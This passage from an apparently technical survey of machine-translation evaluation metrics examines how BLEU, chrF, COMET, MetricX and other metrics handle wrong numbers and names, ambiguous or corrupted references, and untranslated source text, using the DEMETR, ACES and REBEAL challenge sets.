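Learned metrics seem to do much better on the other large challenge set of 2022. Karpinska, Raj and colleagues (2022), in *DEMETR*, collected 100 sentences in each of ten languages, translated them into English with Google Translate and repaired any serious mistakes. They altered these translations using 35 types of change, from deleting a full stop to reversing the meaning. As in level 1, each altered version forms a minimal pair with the unaltered translation, differing from it in only one respect.

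Karpinska and colleagues tested 14 metrics and counted how often each gave the original translation a strictly higher score. Across all types of change, BLEU did so in 78.7% of cases and chrF in 87.5%. COMET did so in 94.8%, BERTScore and BLEURT-20 (a learned metric that does not use the source) in 98.1%, and Prism, the best metric, in 98.9%. The table shows the percentage of pairs that each metric ranked correctly for four of the changes.

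| Change | BLEU | chrF | BERTScore | BLEURT-20 | COMET | COMET-QE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two neighbouring words swapped | 72.9 | 82.2 | 98.6 | 98.5 | 98.4 | 97.8 |
| Name replaced | 90.5 | 98.7 | 99.1 | 100.0 | 98.8 | 85.4 |
| Number replaced | 89.0 | 96.5 | 98.9 | 98.7 | 80.4 | 53.2 |
| One word left untranslated | 73.1 | 95.2 | 99.8 | 99.1 | 99.2 | 98.3 |

Some of BLEU's failures are ties, where the original and altered translations get the same score. If a word in the original translation already differs from the reference, replacing it with a Polish word may not change any of BLEU's counts. Learned metrics can still detect the change because they compare meanings as well as exact words.

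Numbers are the exception. In one pair, the year in which China opened its consulate in Houston changes from 1979 to 1997. COMET missed about one such error in five, and COMET-QE, which compares the translation only with the source, did little better than chance. Chantal Amrhein and Rico Sennrich had already found the same weakness for names and numbers in COMET, using a different method. Both of the models that Karpinska and colleagues tested had been trained on MQM ratings, so such training does not always help as it helped MetricX.

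The lack of a reference doesn't explain COMET-QE's result either, because the reference-free version of Prism ranked 99.5% of the number pairs correctly. Prism uses a translation model to judge how well a candidate fits the source or the reference. It may do better because a translation model has to predict every word of its output, so its training penalizes a wrong digit directly, whereas COMET-QE learned from one rating per sentence. COMET-QE also had more basic problems, choosing the right translation over an unrelated sentence only about half the time.

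### Why level 3 is harder

BERTScore, BLEURT-20 and COMET each ranked over 98% of DEMETR's swapped-word pairs correctly, but learned reference-based metrics ranked only about half of the PAWS-X pairs correctly on average, where words also change places. DEMETR swaps neighbouring words without keeping the sentence grammatical, which produces text such as "imported this into country". A metric can penalize this as bad English without comparing the sentences' meanings. The wrong PAWS-X sentences are fluent, so a metric can't identify them this way.

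The main difference between the name and number tests and the synonym test is whether overlap with the reference favours the correct translation. In a minimal pair for names or numbers, the correct one usually occurs in the reference and the wrong one does not, so rewarding overlap leads to the right answer. Although chrF only counts matching characters, it ranked 98.7% of the name pairs and 96.5% of the number pairs correctly, well ahead of COMET on numbers. In the synonym test, overlap doesn't help with the word being tested, and at level 3 it favours the wrong translation. On the hallucination errors in ACES, where many of the wrong translations are altered references, chrF had a tau of −0.14, which means it ranked 43% of pairs correctly.

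The size of the penalty matters too, and Karpinska and colleagues measured it separately. Because metrics use different scales, they divided the drop that an error causes by the drop that results from deleting the whole translation:

$$z = \frac{s(t) - s(t')}{s(t) - s(\text{empty})}$$

Here $s$ is the metric's score, $t$ the original translation and $t'$ the altered one. Most metrics do not accept an empty text, so a single full stop stood in for the empty translation. For the learned metrics, a wrong number gave values of $z$ between 0.004 and 0.07, so it lowered the score at most 7% as much as removing the whole translation did.

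BERTScore ranked 98.9% of the number pairs correctly, but with an average $z$ of 0.044. Lowercasing the whole sentence had a $z$ of 0.33, more than seven times as high, and separating punctuation from words had a $z$ of 0.26. COMET-QE penalized swapping two neighbouring words (0.41) more than a wrong name (0.16), although readers can easily correct the word order but cannot spot the wrong name.

These values explain how a metric can pass nearly every minimal pair and still fail at level 3. In the previous section's terms, $m$, the advantage for the right meaning, is small for a number error. A small $m$ is enough to pass a DEMETR pair, because $b$, the wrong translation's advantage for repeating the reference's words, is zero or negative there. At level 3, $b$ includes the effect of every word in which the correct translation differs from the reference. If lower-case letters alone lower the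 score seven times as much as a wrong number, a new sentence structure and several synonyms could easily lower it more than the error does.

Level 3 is an extreme case, since a real system will rarely reproduce a human translation word for word and get one name wrong. Minimal pairs are the opposite extreme and also unrealistic, because two systems seldom produce sentences that differ only in one name. A developer comparing two systems usually has candidates that differ in several words, some closer to the reference than others. A wrong number in one of them changes the ranking only if the metric's small penalty for it outweighs the other differences.

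## What metrics do when the reference is wrong

In nearly all the tests so far, the reference was a correct and complete translation, so a metric could in principle find the better candidate without using the source. It can't when the reference is ambiguous or contains an error. In these cases, how hybrid metrics such as COMET rank the candidates depends on how much weight they give the source and the reference.

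### Ambiguous references

In the ACES item about the manager who fired a baker, only the German source shows that the baker is a woman. ACES has 4,766 pairs of this kind. Amrhein and colleagues started from English sentences such as "The manager fired the baker because she was too rebellious". They deleted the clause that reveals the gender, added "female" or "male", and used Google Translate to translate the result into German, French or Italian, where the form of the noun usually shows the gender. They then deleted the translated word for "female" or "male" and used the translation as the source. The reference was the English sentence without either word.

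Two smaller groups work the same way. In one, the German source is a question about what "Brühe" (broth) means. The reference uses the ambiguous word "stock", and the candidates use "vegetable stock" and "penny stock". In the other, the reference uses "since", which can refer to time or to a cause. The French or German source shows which is meant, and the candidates use "from the time" and "because".

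Most of the items come in sets where the same two candidates appear twice, once with a source that makes the first correct and once with a source that makes the second correct. A metric that doesn't use the source gives the candidates the same scores both times, so it ranks them correctly once and incorrectly once, and its average tau is about zero. The table shows this for BERTScore, which doesn't take the source as input. All the metrics are from 2022 or earlier.

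| Metric | Compares the candidate with | "Female" is correct | "Male" is correct | All ambiguous items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | Reference | −0.42 | 0.41 | −0.001 |
| COMET-20 | Source and reference | −0.50 | 0.68 | 0.097 |
| UniTE | Source and reference | −0.55 | 0.66 | 0.027 |
| COMET-22 | Source and reference | 0.97 | −0.13 | 0.333 |
| COMET-QE | Source | 0.66 | −0.62 | 0.013 |
| UniTE-src | Source | 0.98 | 0.45 | 0.552 |
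| COMETKiwi | Source | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.673 |

COMET-22 was the best hybrid metric, ranking 67% of pairs correctly, and COMETKiwi was the best reference-free metric, at 84%. The two are closely related, since each combines two models and one of COMETKiwi's is a reference-free version of one of COMET-22's. The difference is even larger within the UniTE family, which scored 51% with the reference and 78% without it. Metrics do worse with the reference on these items even though it contains nothing false.

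Most of the weaker metrics consistently favour one answer rather than scoring at random. COMET-20 and UniTE favour "male", while COMET-22 favours "female" so strongly that it ranks 98% of the female items correctly but only 44% of the male ones. COMET-QE doesn't use a reference, but it still averages about 50% because it also favours "female". Leaving out the reference therefore doesn't guarantee that a metric uses the source well.

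A companion test measures the use of the source more directly. The reference states that the air in the house was cooler than in the apartment, and each candidate adds a reason. The correct candidate says the apartment's air conditioner was broken, and the incorrect one says the house's was. In one version, the source doesn't give the reason either, so identifying the correct candidate requires common sense. In the other, the source gives the reason, so any improvement must come from using the source. COMETKiwi's tau rose by 0.338 and COMET-22's by 0.190. UniTE's rose by 0.216 without the reference but only 0.042 with it.

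### Which words a metric treats as errors

Another way to study the balance between the two inputs is to look inside the metrics. Rei, Guerreiro and colleagues (2023), in *The Inside Story*, applied explanation methods to COMET and UniTE to rate how important each word of a candidate was to its score. If a metric lowers a score because of an error, the words in that error should get high ratings. Rei and colleagues compared the ratings with errors that human experts had marked in translations from the 2021 WMT competition. They measured the match by AUC, the probability that a method rates a random wrong word above a random correct one, which is 0.5 by chance.

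For COMET, the best method takes each word vector of the candidate and finds the most similar vector in another text. A word without a close counterpart is probably an error. The AUC was 0.614 with the source as the other text, 0.679 with the reference and 0.669 with both, so adding the source to the reference made the result slightly worse. For UniTE, which processes the texts together, a different method worked best. Its AUC was 0.660 with the source, 0.684 with the reference and 0.693 with both.

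Rei and colleagues conclude that reference-based metrics may in some cases largely ignore the source. Their result for COMET concerns the word vectors, though, and they didn't examine how COMET's final network combines the sentence vectors into a score. The network could give the source more or less weight than the word vectors suggest.

Rei and colleagues also planted serious errors in Chinese–English translations. COMET's explanations were worse than UniTE's at locating wrong names, wrong numbers and reversed negations. The researchers suspect that because COMET encodes each text separately, numbers get similar vectors in every sentence, so a wrong number still has a close counterpart. Giving UniTE the source as well as the reference clearly helped only with number errors.

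### Replacing one input at a time

Gain, Appicharla and Ekbal (2026), in *Source-Free MT Evaluation Is Not MT Evaluation*, tested the scores themselves. They took 6,902 good translations from ACES, in 14 translation directions, and scored each one three times. The first time, the metric received the right source $s$ and the right reference $r$. They then replaced the source with one from a random other item in the same language pair, $s'$, and finally restored it and replaced the reference instead, with $r'$. The translation $g$ stayed the same. For a metric $M$, the two kinds of damage are

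$$\Delta_{\text{src}} = M(s, g, r) - M(s', g, r), \qquad \Delta_{\text{ref}} = M(s, g, r) - M(s, g, r')$$

Replacing the source makes $g$ a translation of the wrong sentence, so it should get a very low score, but replacing the reference leaves $g$ a good translation of its source. A metric that based its scores on the source would therefore have a ratio of $\Delta_{\text{ref}}$ to $\Delta_{\text{src}}$ well below 1. The table gives average scores and ratios for three hybrid metrics. MetricX-24 counts penalty points, so a higher score is worse and the signs are reversed.

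| | COMET | XCOMET-XXL | MetricX-24-Hybrid-XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original score | 0.882 | 0.846 | 3.23 |
| Score with source replaced | 0.840 | 0.438 | 12.47 |
| Score with reference replaced | 0.446 | 0.236 | 15.59 |
| Ratio of damage, all items | 10.43 | 1.50 | 1.34 |
| Ratio, translation into English | 11.19 | 1.51 | 1.68 |
| Ratio, translation out of English | 9.47 | 1.47 | 0.99 |
| Items where replacing the reference did more damage | 99.5% | 96.2% | 74.9% |

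COMET scores a translation 0.840 when it is paired with the wrong source sentence, only 5% less than when it is paired with the right one. The score fell for 98% of items, so COMET does respond to the source, but the effect is tiny. This is consistent with COMET's design, which uses the source only in comparisons between sentence vectors.

XCOMET-XXL's score falls by about half when the source is wrong. Gain and colleagues suggest that this metric uses the source more because its training includes finding individual errors. A wrong reference still changes its score more than a wrong source does on nearly every item.

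MetricX-24 behaves differently depending on the translation direction. Into English, replacing the reference did more damage in 96% of items. Out of English, the two kinds of replacement were about equally harmful on average, but the ratio was 0.80 for English into German and 1.70 for English into Russian. One explanation is that the metric relies more on whichever text is in English. Gain and colleagues point out that their data cannot confirm this, because every language pair has English on one side, so greater reliance on English text looks the same as reliance that depends on the direction. Testing pairs without English, such as German and Japanese, would separate the two explanations.

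### How far a metric should trust the reference

Relying on the reference is usually reasonable. Comparing two sentences in the same language is easier than comparing sentences in different languages, and the source and the reference rarely conflict in metrics' training data. A metric can therefore do well without learning which one to rely on when they conflict.

Gain and colleagues accept that references are useful evidence, but argue that a good translation by definition preserves the meaning of the source, so the source should take priority when the two conflict. This is compatible with the case for relying on the reference, which concerns average accuracy on data where such conflicts are rare.

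Random replacement is a more serious problem for the experiment, because translators rarely produce a reference unrelated to its source. Real references contain a wrong name, a missing phrase or a clumsy expression. An unrelated sentence may change a metric's score a lot, while a small error may hardly change it, so the ratios can't predict the harm from ordinary mistakes. The finding stated in the title of *Trained MT Metrics Learn to Cope with Machine-translated References* (2023) is one reason to expect less harm, since machine-translated references tend to be imperfect.

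The objection also applies less to the half of the experiment where the candidate translates the wrong sentence. A low score is partly justified when the reference is unrelated, because one of the metric's two sources of evidence counts against the candidate. COMET's score of 0.840 for a translation of the wrong sentence is harder to justify, because COMET receives both the source and the candidate, and they don't match at all.

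### How often references contain errors

*REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) collects evidence on the quality of human references. WMT's annotators mark errors in both the references and the system translations, so the references can be ranked alongside the systems. In 2022 and 2023, a human reference ranked first in five of the six language pairs with such data. In 2024, a reference ranked first in none of the three pairs. The reference ranked second of 15 entries for Japanese to Chinese and eighth of 15 for English to Spanish, and the two references for English to German ranked sixth and ninth of 19.

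Between 19% and 87% of reference segments (sentences or short passages) contained at least one marked error, depending on the language pair. Kim and colleagues attribute the wide range partly to how thoroughly annotators marked errors. Many of these errors are slight. Wrong names make up 2.6%, 7.4% and 14.7% of reference errors in the only three datasets that list them separately. In 87% of the references with wrong names, only one name was wrong.

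### Seven ways to corrupt a reference

The REBEAL benchmark introduces controlled errors into references. It contains 705 segments translated from English into each of German, Chinese and Korean, with references that human editors had corrected. Kim and colleagues corrupted the references in seven ways, kept the candidate fixed and recorded how the score changed. Native speakers who compared clean and corrupted references preferred the clean one in 99.8% of cases and called the rest ties.

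Let $h$ be the candidate, $r$ the clean reference and $\tilde r$ the corrupted one. The violation rate $\nu$ is the share of segments in which corruption raises the score, and the gap $\Delta$ is the average fall:

$$\nu = \frac{\text{segments with } M(h, \tilde r) > M(h, r)}{\text{all segments}}, \qquad \Delta = \text{average of } \big( M(h, r) - M(h, \tilde r) \big)$$

Kim and colleagues reverse the sign of MetricX scores so that higher is better for every metric. Three of the eight metrics are reference-free, so their scores can't change with the reference and serve only as a baseline. The table gives the violation rates of the other five, averaged over the three languages.

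| Corruption of the reference | chrF | BERTScore | UniTE | XCOMET-XXL | MetricX-24-XXL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typing errors | 0% | 0% | 1% | 2% | 1% |
| Words copied from the source | 1% | 0% | 0% | 1% | 1% |
| Translation into a third language | 0% | 0% | 4% | 12% | 14% |
| Neighbouring segment instead of the right one | 0% | 4% | 6% | 4% | 4% |
| Neighbouring segment added at the end | 0% | 0% | 3% | 3% | 0% |
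| Negation added or removed | 6% | 5% | 2% | 7% | 4% |
| Names replaced | 98% | 95% | 65% | 27% | 23% |

These rates are low for most corruptions, but a low rate doesn't necessarily mean that the metric measures quality well. Changing the reference doesn't change the quality of the candidate, so a metric that compared the candidate with the source would keep its score the same. Kim and colleagues count a falling score as robust, while Gain and colleagues count a large fall as a fault. When REBEAL replaced the reference with the neighbouring segment, XCOMET-XXL's score fell by 0.463, which is a success by the first standard and a failure by the second.

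The two standards have different goals. Kim and colleagues write that a metric should ignore typing errors and wrong-language text, but a metric that fully ignored them would have a gap of zero. The violation rate can detect only a narrower problem, in which an error in the reference raises a candidate's score.

In the third-language test, REBEAL might replace a German reference with a Chinese translation of the same source. This substitution lowered the chrF score by 40 points on a scale of 100, because the two texts share almost no characters. Kim and colleagues count this as detection, although the resulting score is useless. The MetricX-24 score fell by only 0.78 points, compared with 7.11 for the neighbouring segment. The Chinese text has the same meaning as the source, so a small drop is reasonable for a metric that can process Chinese, though Kim and colleagues consider it a weakness.

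The small gap suggests that the language of a text has little influence on the score, which is a problem when the candidate is in the wrong language. XCOMET-XXL's scores also depend on segment length. With wrong-language references for German, its average score was 0.83 for the shortest segments, close to the score with a clean reference, and 0.24 for the longest.

Copied source words had a much larger effect. MetricX-24's score fell by 8.07 points when they replaced 30% of the reference and by 10.6 points at 90%, so most of the drop had already occurred at 30%. But the published example mixes German and English words in a random order, starting "runtime sie aufgeladen charge, hours," unlike a sentence that a translator left partly in English. The scrambled grammar could have caused the drop as much as the copied words did.

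### Why swapped names raise the chrF score

Violation rates are highest for names, and the paper's main claim, that no metric detects a wrong name in the reference, is based on these rates. When Kim and colleagues replaced names, chrF rose by 43.3 points on average, which a change of names alone should not cause.

In the earlier example, the candidate "However, Michael Jackson, Prince, and Madonna were influences on the album" shares all 11 of its words with the reference. If "Madonna" becomes "Garza" in the reference, the candidate shares only 10. Replacing a name that the candidate has right can only remove matches, apart from a few letters that the new name may share with the candidate. The score could rise a little if the candidate had a different form of the original name, but not by 43 points.

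The rise was also largest where the fewest names changed. It was 49.3 points for the third of segments with the fewest names, 43.3 for the middle third and 32.5 for the third with the most. If replacing names caused the rise, segments with more replacements should show a larger rise.

We can use the results for the third language to estimate how close the "swapped" references were to the candidates. A reference in a different script shares almost no characters with the candidate, so chrF is near zero. The drop in chrF in that test is therefore roughly the score with a clean reference. Adding the rise in chrF from the name test gives the approximate score with a swapped reference.

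| Target language | Approximate score, clean reference | Rise with swapped names | Approximate score, swapped reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 52.6 | 32.8 | 85.4 |
| Korean | 30.1 | 52.9 | 83.0 |
| Chinese | 37.4 | 44.1 | 81.5 |

These sums are rough because the name test uses only the 347 to 425 segments per language in which a program found a name. But the clean scores differ by more than 20 points between languages, while the swapped scores are all between 81 and 86. Two independent translations of a sentence are unlikely to agree this closely in all three languages, so the swapped references look like near-copies of the candidates.

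The construction procedure that Kim and colleagues describe in an appendix can't produce such copies from the clean references. The program spaCy finds the names in a reference, and the language model GPT-5.5 receives a list of them and returns a replacement for each. GPT-5.5 doesn't rewrite the rest of the sentence, so everything except the names should stay the same.

Their example doesn't fit this description. The English source describes a device that runs for about 4 hours on a full charge. The clean German reference is "Wenn sie aufgeladen ist, habe ich eine Laufzeit von etwa 4 Stunden." The version with swapped names is "Weber aufgeladen hält es ungefähr 4 Stunden." It has 7 words instead of 12 and shares only "aufgeladen", "4" and "Stunden" with the clean reference. Neither the source nor the clean reference contains a name.

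The most likely explanation is that the swap started from a different translation. "Voll aufgeladen hält es ungefähr 4 Stunden" is natural German for "Fully charged, it lasts about 4 hours." A program looking for names could mistake the capitalised "Voll" for one, and the language model would then replace it with a surname such as "Weber". If this other translation was also the candidate, or very close to it, that would explain all the odd results. The score would rise because the swapped reference is nearly identical to the candidate, and it would rise most when few names change because the two then match most closely. This is an inference, since Kim and colleagues don't say which translation they used as the candidate in this test, but comparing the benchmark's clean and swapped files would confirm it or rule it out.

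If the inference is right, the figures for chrF and BERTScore don't show how those metrics handle names, and the figures for the strongest learned metrics would suggest that they do respond to wrong names. A reference that nearly copies the candidate should raise a reference-based score, yet XCOMET-XXL's score fell by 0.06 on average and MetricX-24's by 1.18 points. Something must have outweighed the extra overlap, most likely the wrong names. Overlap would also explain why learned metrics are weakest when only one name is wrong, since those references would be the closest copies.

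Another experiment seems to contradict this explanation. Kim and colleagues showed the corrupted references to a translation model, Qwen3.5-27B, and asked it to translate the source. They measured how much farther its output moved from the clean reference, in edits per 100 words. Swapped names moved it by 1.4, as one would expect if the references differed only in their names. The other six corruptions moved it by between 23.1 and 25.2. But adding or removing a negation also changes just a word or two, and it moved the output nearly as much as switching the reference to another language did (23.6 and 25.2). The measure evidently doesn't follow the size of the change, so it can't show what the swapped references looked like. It also only weakly supports Kim and colleagues' conclusion that translation models handle wrong names well while metrics built on similar models do not.

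### Effects on system rankings

Kim and colleagues also ranked nine translation systems with clean and corrupted references. Five of the corruptions reversed the order of at most two of the 36 system pairs, even though some lowered scores considerably. A corruption that lowers every system's score by about the same amount does not change the ranking.

Swapped names reversed 6 to 8 pairs for chrF, depending on the language, and 1 to 3 for XCOMET-XXL and MetricX-24. If the swapped references came from a particular translation, systems with similar wording would gain from them, which could reverse pairs regardless of the names. References in a third language reversed at most one pair for chrF and 3 or 4 for the two learned metrics. This result doesn't depend on the name test, and it qualifies the view that a foreign-language reference is harmless. The scores barely changed on average, but the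 size of the change differed between systems.

Kim and colleagues write that corruption changes which system ranks first. The number of reversed pairs doesn't establish this, because a reversed pair could be the systems ranked seventh and eighth.

### References with real errors

Kim and colleagues tested naturally occurring errors using the two human references for English–German from 2024. They treated one as the candidate and scored it against the other. Of the 288 segments where the candidate had no marked errors, the reference was also free of errors in 73 and flawed in 215.

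All three metrics had lower average scores on segments with flawed references than on those with sound ones: 52.2 versus 59.9 for chrF, 0.910 versus 0.961 for XCOMET-XXL, and 0.895 versus 0.963 for COMETKiwi-XXL. COMETKiwi-XXL never sees the reference, so the segments with flawed references must differ in other ways, and are probably harder to translate. The gap was smaller for XCOMET-XXL than for COMETKiwi-XXL, so these averages give no evidence that real errors in the reference harmed XCOMET-XXL.

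Kim and colleagues put more weight on correlations with MQM ratings. chrF's correlation fell from 0.14 with clean references to −0.16 with flawed ones, while MetricX-24's stayed nearly the same (0.26 and 0.24). These correlations are hard to interpret because a correlation needs ratings that vary. None of the 288 candidates has marked errors, so they should all have a perfect MQM score. The paper doesn't explain which ratings it used instead.

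### Combining scores with and without a reference

A user who distrusts a reference could combine a reference-based score with a reference-free one. Kim and colleagues tried three ways to do this for the swapped names. The first was to average the two scores. If $Q$ is the reference-free score, corruption raises the average exactly when

$$\frac{M(h, \tilde r) + Q}{2} > \frac{M(h, r) + Q}{2}$$

$Q$ is the same on both sides and cancels out, so the violation rate can't change.

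Taking the lower of the reference-based score and the reference-free score $Q$ reduced XCOMET-XXL's violation rate from 38% to 21% on the segments with the fewest names. This was largely because it ignored the reference, as $Q$ was the lower score in 55% to 80% of segments. If $Q$ is lower with both the clean and the corrupted reference, the result doesn't change, which counts as a pass.

The third method used the difference between the two scores as a warning that the reference might be wrong. Its AUC was between 0.85 and 0.88 for copied source words and neighbouring segments, where 0.5 is chance. For swapped names, it was 0.52 with XCOMET-XXL. Reporting both scores could help users find badly misaligned references with little extra effort, but probably not subtle errors.

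Kim and colleagues conclude that only training can fix the problem with names, and they suggest training metrics to check that names in the source and the candidate agree. COMET-QE's weakness on wrong names in DEMETR also supports this conclusion, and this evidence doesn't depend on the swapped references.

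## Source text copied instead of translated

Errors in the reference don't affect a reference-free metric, but it can compare a candidate only with the source. This makes it vulnerable when a translation system returns its input unchanged, as weak systems sometimes do. A reader would reject a German sentence as an English translation of itself, but a metric that measures similarity to the source would score it as a perfect match.

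To test how metrics handle copied source text, Amrhein and colleagues took sentences from FLORES-200, XNLI and PAWS-X and used the source itself as the incorrect translation. The correct translation is machine translation output, which may also contain errors. They expected reference-free metrics that use embeddings to fail on copies, because a copy has the same embedding as the source.

### Why a copy gets a perfect cosine

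The simplest metric of this kind passes the source and the candidate separately through a multilingual encoder to get vectors $s$ and $h$. The score is their cosine similarity, which BERTScore also uses to compare words, and it cannot exceed 1.

A copy is the same text as the source, so the encoder gives both the same vector. Then $h = s$ and the score is exactly 1, the maximum. A real translation can at best tie with the copy, and ACES counts ties as wrong. The metric therefore fails every item and gets a tau of −1, however good its encoder is.

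A small example shows why a better encoder doesn't help. Suppose an encoder describes each sentence with three numbers. The first two represent meaning, and the third is positive for German and negative for English. The German source is (2, 2, 1) and the English reference is (2, 2, −1). A decent English translation that differs slightly in meaning is (2, 1, −2). The last two columns of the table show the cosines for an encoder that keeps only the first two numbers and so ignores language.

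| Candidate | With source | With reference | With source, language ignored | With reference, language ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the source | 1 | 0.78 | 1 | 1 |
| English translation | 0.44 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

When the metric uses the source text, an untranslated copy scores higher than a translation with both encoders. The gap is larger with the encoder that records the language, because the translation loses points for being in English. The encoder that ignores the language narrows the gap, but even a translation with exactly the right meaning would only match the copy's score.

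The same holds for a version of BERTScore that compares the candidate with the source. Each word of the copy matches itself in the source with a similarity of 1, so precision, recall and $F_1$ are all 1. If a system copies the source but changes one word, the vectors will usually still be almost the same, and few real translations will score higher.

Training on human ratings cannot remove this flaw as long as the score remains a cosine, because the fine-tuned encoder still gives identical texts identical vectors. One example is XLsim, a 2023 metric that Amrhein and colleagues describe as a pair of identical encoders trained on WMT ratings with a loss based on cosine similarity. On untranslated text, the version that uses a reference had a tau of 0.643, while the reference-free version had −0.694, the lowest of the 33 metrics tested that year.

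### Scores on untranslated text

The published scores combine copied sentences with sentences in which only a word or phrase is untranslated. The table shows a selection from 2022. All the metrics except chrF are reference-free.

| Metric | How it scores a candidate | Tau | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniTE-src | Trained model that reads source and candidate together | −0.462 | 27% |
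| KG-BERTScore | Word vectors, plus a check that names match | −0.456 | 27% |
| HWTSC-Teacher-Sim | Similarity from a fine-tuned sentence encoder | −0.269 | 37% |
| Cross-QE | Trained model based on COMET-QE | −0.246 | 38% |
| COMETKiwi | Two trained models that read source and candidate together | 0.230 | 62% |
| MS-COMET-QE-22 | Trained model that encodes the texts separately | 0.388 | 69% |
| chrF | Characters shared with the reference | 0.781 | 89% |

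Moghe and colleagues give different figures for two of these metrics in their later journal article: −0.615 for UniTE-src and −0.094 for Cross-QE. By either set of figures, both metrics rank most of the pairs wrongly.

This category has so little weight in the ACES-Score that KG-BERTScore came first in 2022 despite scoring below chrF on it. Matching chrF would have raised KG-BERTScore's total by 1.2 points, from 17.3 to 18.5. In 2023, the two metrics with the highest totals, COMETKiwi and a new version of KG-BERTScore, both had negative scores on untranslated text.

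Amrhein and colleagues also plotted the results for copied sentences alone. Some reference-free metrics almost always scored the copy above the correct translation, as expected from the cosine argument. COMETKiwi and MS-COMET-QE-22 usually scored the copy lower, so their modest results in the table must come from the other items.

Those items are the untranslated words from the synonym test, corrected with either the reference's word or a synonym. Amrhein and colleagues also counted words that a system had partly adapted to the target language. In one example, the French "comédiens de doublage" (dubbing actors) became "Doubling-Schauspieler" in German. "Schauspieler" means actors, but "Doubling" is not a German word for dubbing.

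The category therefore has three groups of items, and each counts for a third of the average. BLEU's score of 0.353 is consistent with this, since a metric that ranked every pair correctly except those with synonyms, where BLEU tends to produce ties, would get (1 + 1 − 1)/3 = 0.33.

The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate for single words. If COMETKiwi had a tau of 0.9 on copied sentences, its average on the two groups of word errors was (3 × 0.230 − 0.9)/2 ≈ −0.1, which means it ranked about 45% of pairs correctly. UniTE-src must have done worse. Its average on the word errors was at most −0.19, or about 40% of pairs, even if it chose every copied sentence and so had a tau of −1 on that group. A word left in the source language matches the source exactly, so the preference for copied text probably affects single words too.

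In DEMETR, by contrast, COMET-QE caught nearly all the untranslated words, each of which was inserted into an otherwise sound English sentence. The words in ACES were produced by a translation system, and some, such as "Doubling-Schauspieler", partly resemble the target language. This may make them harder to detect.

### How some trained metrics learned to reject copies

Unlike a cosine metric, a trained metric such as COMET-QE uses a network in its last step to turn the vectors into a score, so the score need not be highest when the vectors are equal. For a copy, the difference $|h - s|$ is zero in every position, and the network could learn to give a low score when it is exactly zero.

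Whether a learned metric penalizes copied source text depends on its training data. Among ordinary translations, a small difference from the source usually goes with a high rating. A network trained on few copies is unlikely to learn that a difference of zero is an exception, and it may score a copy even higher than a good translation.

Amrhein and colleagues suggest that COMETKiwi and MS-COMET-QE-22 have learned language-dependent representations, meaning vectors that reflect the language of a text. This can only be part of the explanation, because in the example with three numbers the encoder records the language and the copy still gets the higher score. Recording the language helps only if the last step of the metric can lower the score when the source and the candidate are in the same language.

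Encoding the source and translation together doesn't explain the difference either, since UniTE-src does this and fails, while MS-COMET-QE-22 encodes them separately and succeeds. MS-COMET-QE-22 does stand out for its training data, which has several times as many human judgements as COMET's and covers 113 languages and 15 domains. That data probably includes output from more weak systems, and so more copies with low ratings.

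UniTE-src has an additional handicap because the UniTE model learns to score a candidate against the source, the reference or both. A candidate identical to the reference deserves the top score, but one identical to the source deserves the lowest. The model may have learned to reward identical text in both cases, since real translations seldom contradict that rule.

Cometoid22, a reference-free metric from 2023, was trained to predict the scores that COMET-22 gave old WMT submissions when it had the reference. In the tests that Amrhein and colleagues ran in 2023, COMET-22 had a tau of 0.718 on untranslated text. The three versions of Cometoid22 scored between −0.119 and −0.046, about the same as a baseline that assigns random scores (−0.083). Cometoid22 did not learn COMET-22's ability to recognise untranslated text, probably because WMT submissions contain too little of it.

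Many reference-free metrics submitted in 2023 did better on copied sentences than those submitted in 2022, but none scored as high as the best of 2022. Across the whole category, MetricX-23-QE-b scored 0.489 and CometKiwi-XXL scored 0.414.

COMETKiwi's own score fell from 0.230 to −0.105 in 2023, when it served as a baseline. Moghe and colleagues found that unchanged metrics gave different results in the two years on about 7% of ACES items, and they suspect that the organisers had processed quotation marks differently. This is unlikely to explain such a large drop, since chrF's score stayed at 0.781 and MS-COMET-QE-22's rose only from 0.388 to 0.394. The organisers may have run a different version of COMETKiwi, for example one of its two models instead of both. If so, a metric's ability to reject copies can depend on which release a developer downloads.

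Metrics that rank these pairs equally well can still differ in sensitivity, the average gap between the two scores in a pair. CometKiwi-XXL and MetricX-23-QE had similar taus on untranslated text (0.414 and 0.379), but their sensitivities were 2.04 and 0.10. A score threshold could therefore remove much of the untranslated text with CometKiwi-XXL but very little with MetricX-23-QE.

### When a reference protects against copies

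Most reference-based metrics performed well to almost perfectly on copied sentences. A real English translation shares the English reference's language and usually many of its words, while a German copy has little in common with it. In the vector example, the translation scores 0.89 and the copy 0.78 when the metric compares them with the reference. Amrhein and colleagues say that the reference acts as "grounding" for the score.

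Relying on the reference caused trouble in earlier tests, but it helps with untranslated text. There, UniTE had a tau of 0.571 with the reference and −0.462 without it, although it did better without the reference on ambiguous items.

Training on MQM ratings helped the 2022 versions of MetricX with wrong names but hurt them on untranslated text, where tau fell from 0.722 to 0.579 for the smaller model and from 0.762 to 0.651 for the larger. The smaller model's sensitivity also fell, from 1.77 to 0.42. The MQM ratings came from the 2020 competition, whose systems were probably too strong to leave much text untranslated.

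The protection depends on the encoder and the languages. If the encoder ignores language, as in the last column of the vector example, the copy has the same meaning as the reference and gets a perfect score, while the real translation loses points for its slight difference in meaning. A string metric does not have this problem as long as the two languages look different in writing.

Even string metrics become less reliable when the source and target languages are closely related. Hindi and Marathi use the same script and write many names identically, so an untranslated Hindi sentence would share some text with a Marathi reference. ACES does not test this with its copied sentences, because their source and target languages are dissimilar. Amrhein and colleagues infer the risk from a related test, in which the incorrect translation is in a language similar to that of the reference and many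 reference-based metrics perform poorly.

### Titles that should stay untranslated

Copying source text is sometimes correct. ACES has 100 English–German items in which the source mentions something, such as a song title, that should stay in its original form. In one, the correct translation keeps the song title "The Toxic Waltz", and the incorrect one changes it to "Der Toxische Walzer".

Metrics that favour copies do well on these items. XLsimQE, the worst metric of 2023 on untranslated text, was the best reference-free metric on titles, with a tau of 0.940. In 2022, UniTE-src scored 0.860 and KG-BERTScore 0.760. MS-COMET-QE-22, which detected copied sentences, scored only 0.240, and CometKiwi-XXL scored 0.320. These two low-scoring metrics may have learned to penalise any source-language text, whether it is a title or a word that the system failed to translate.

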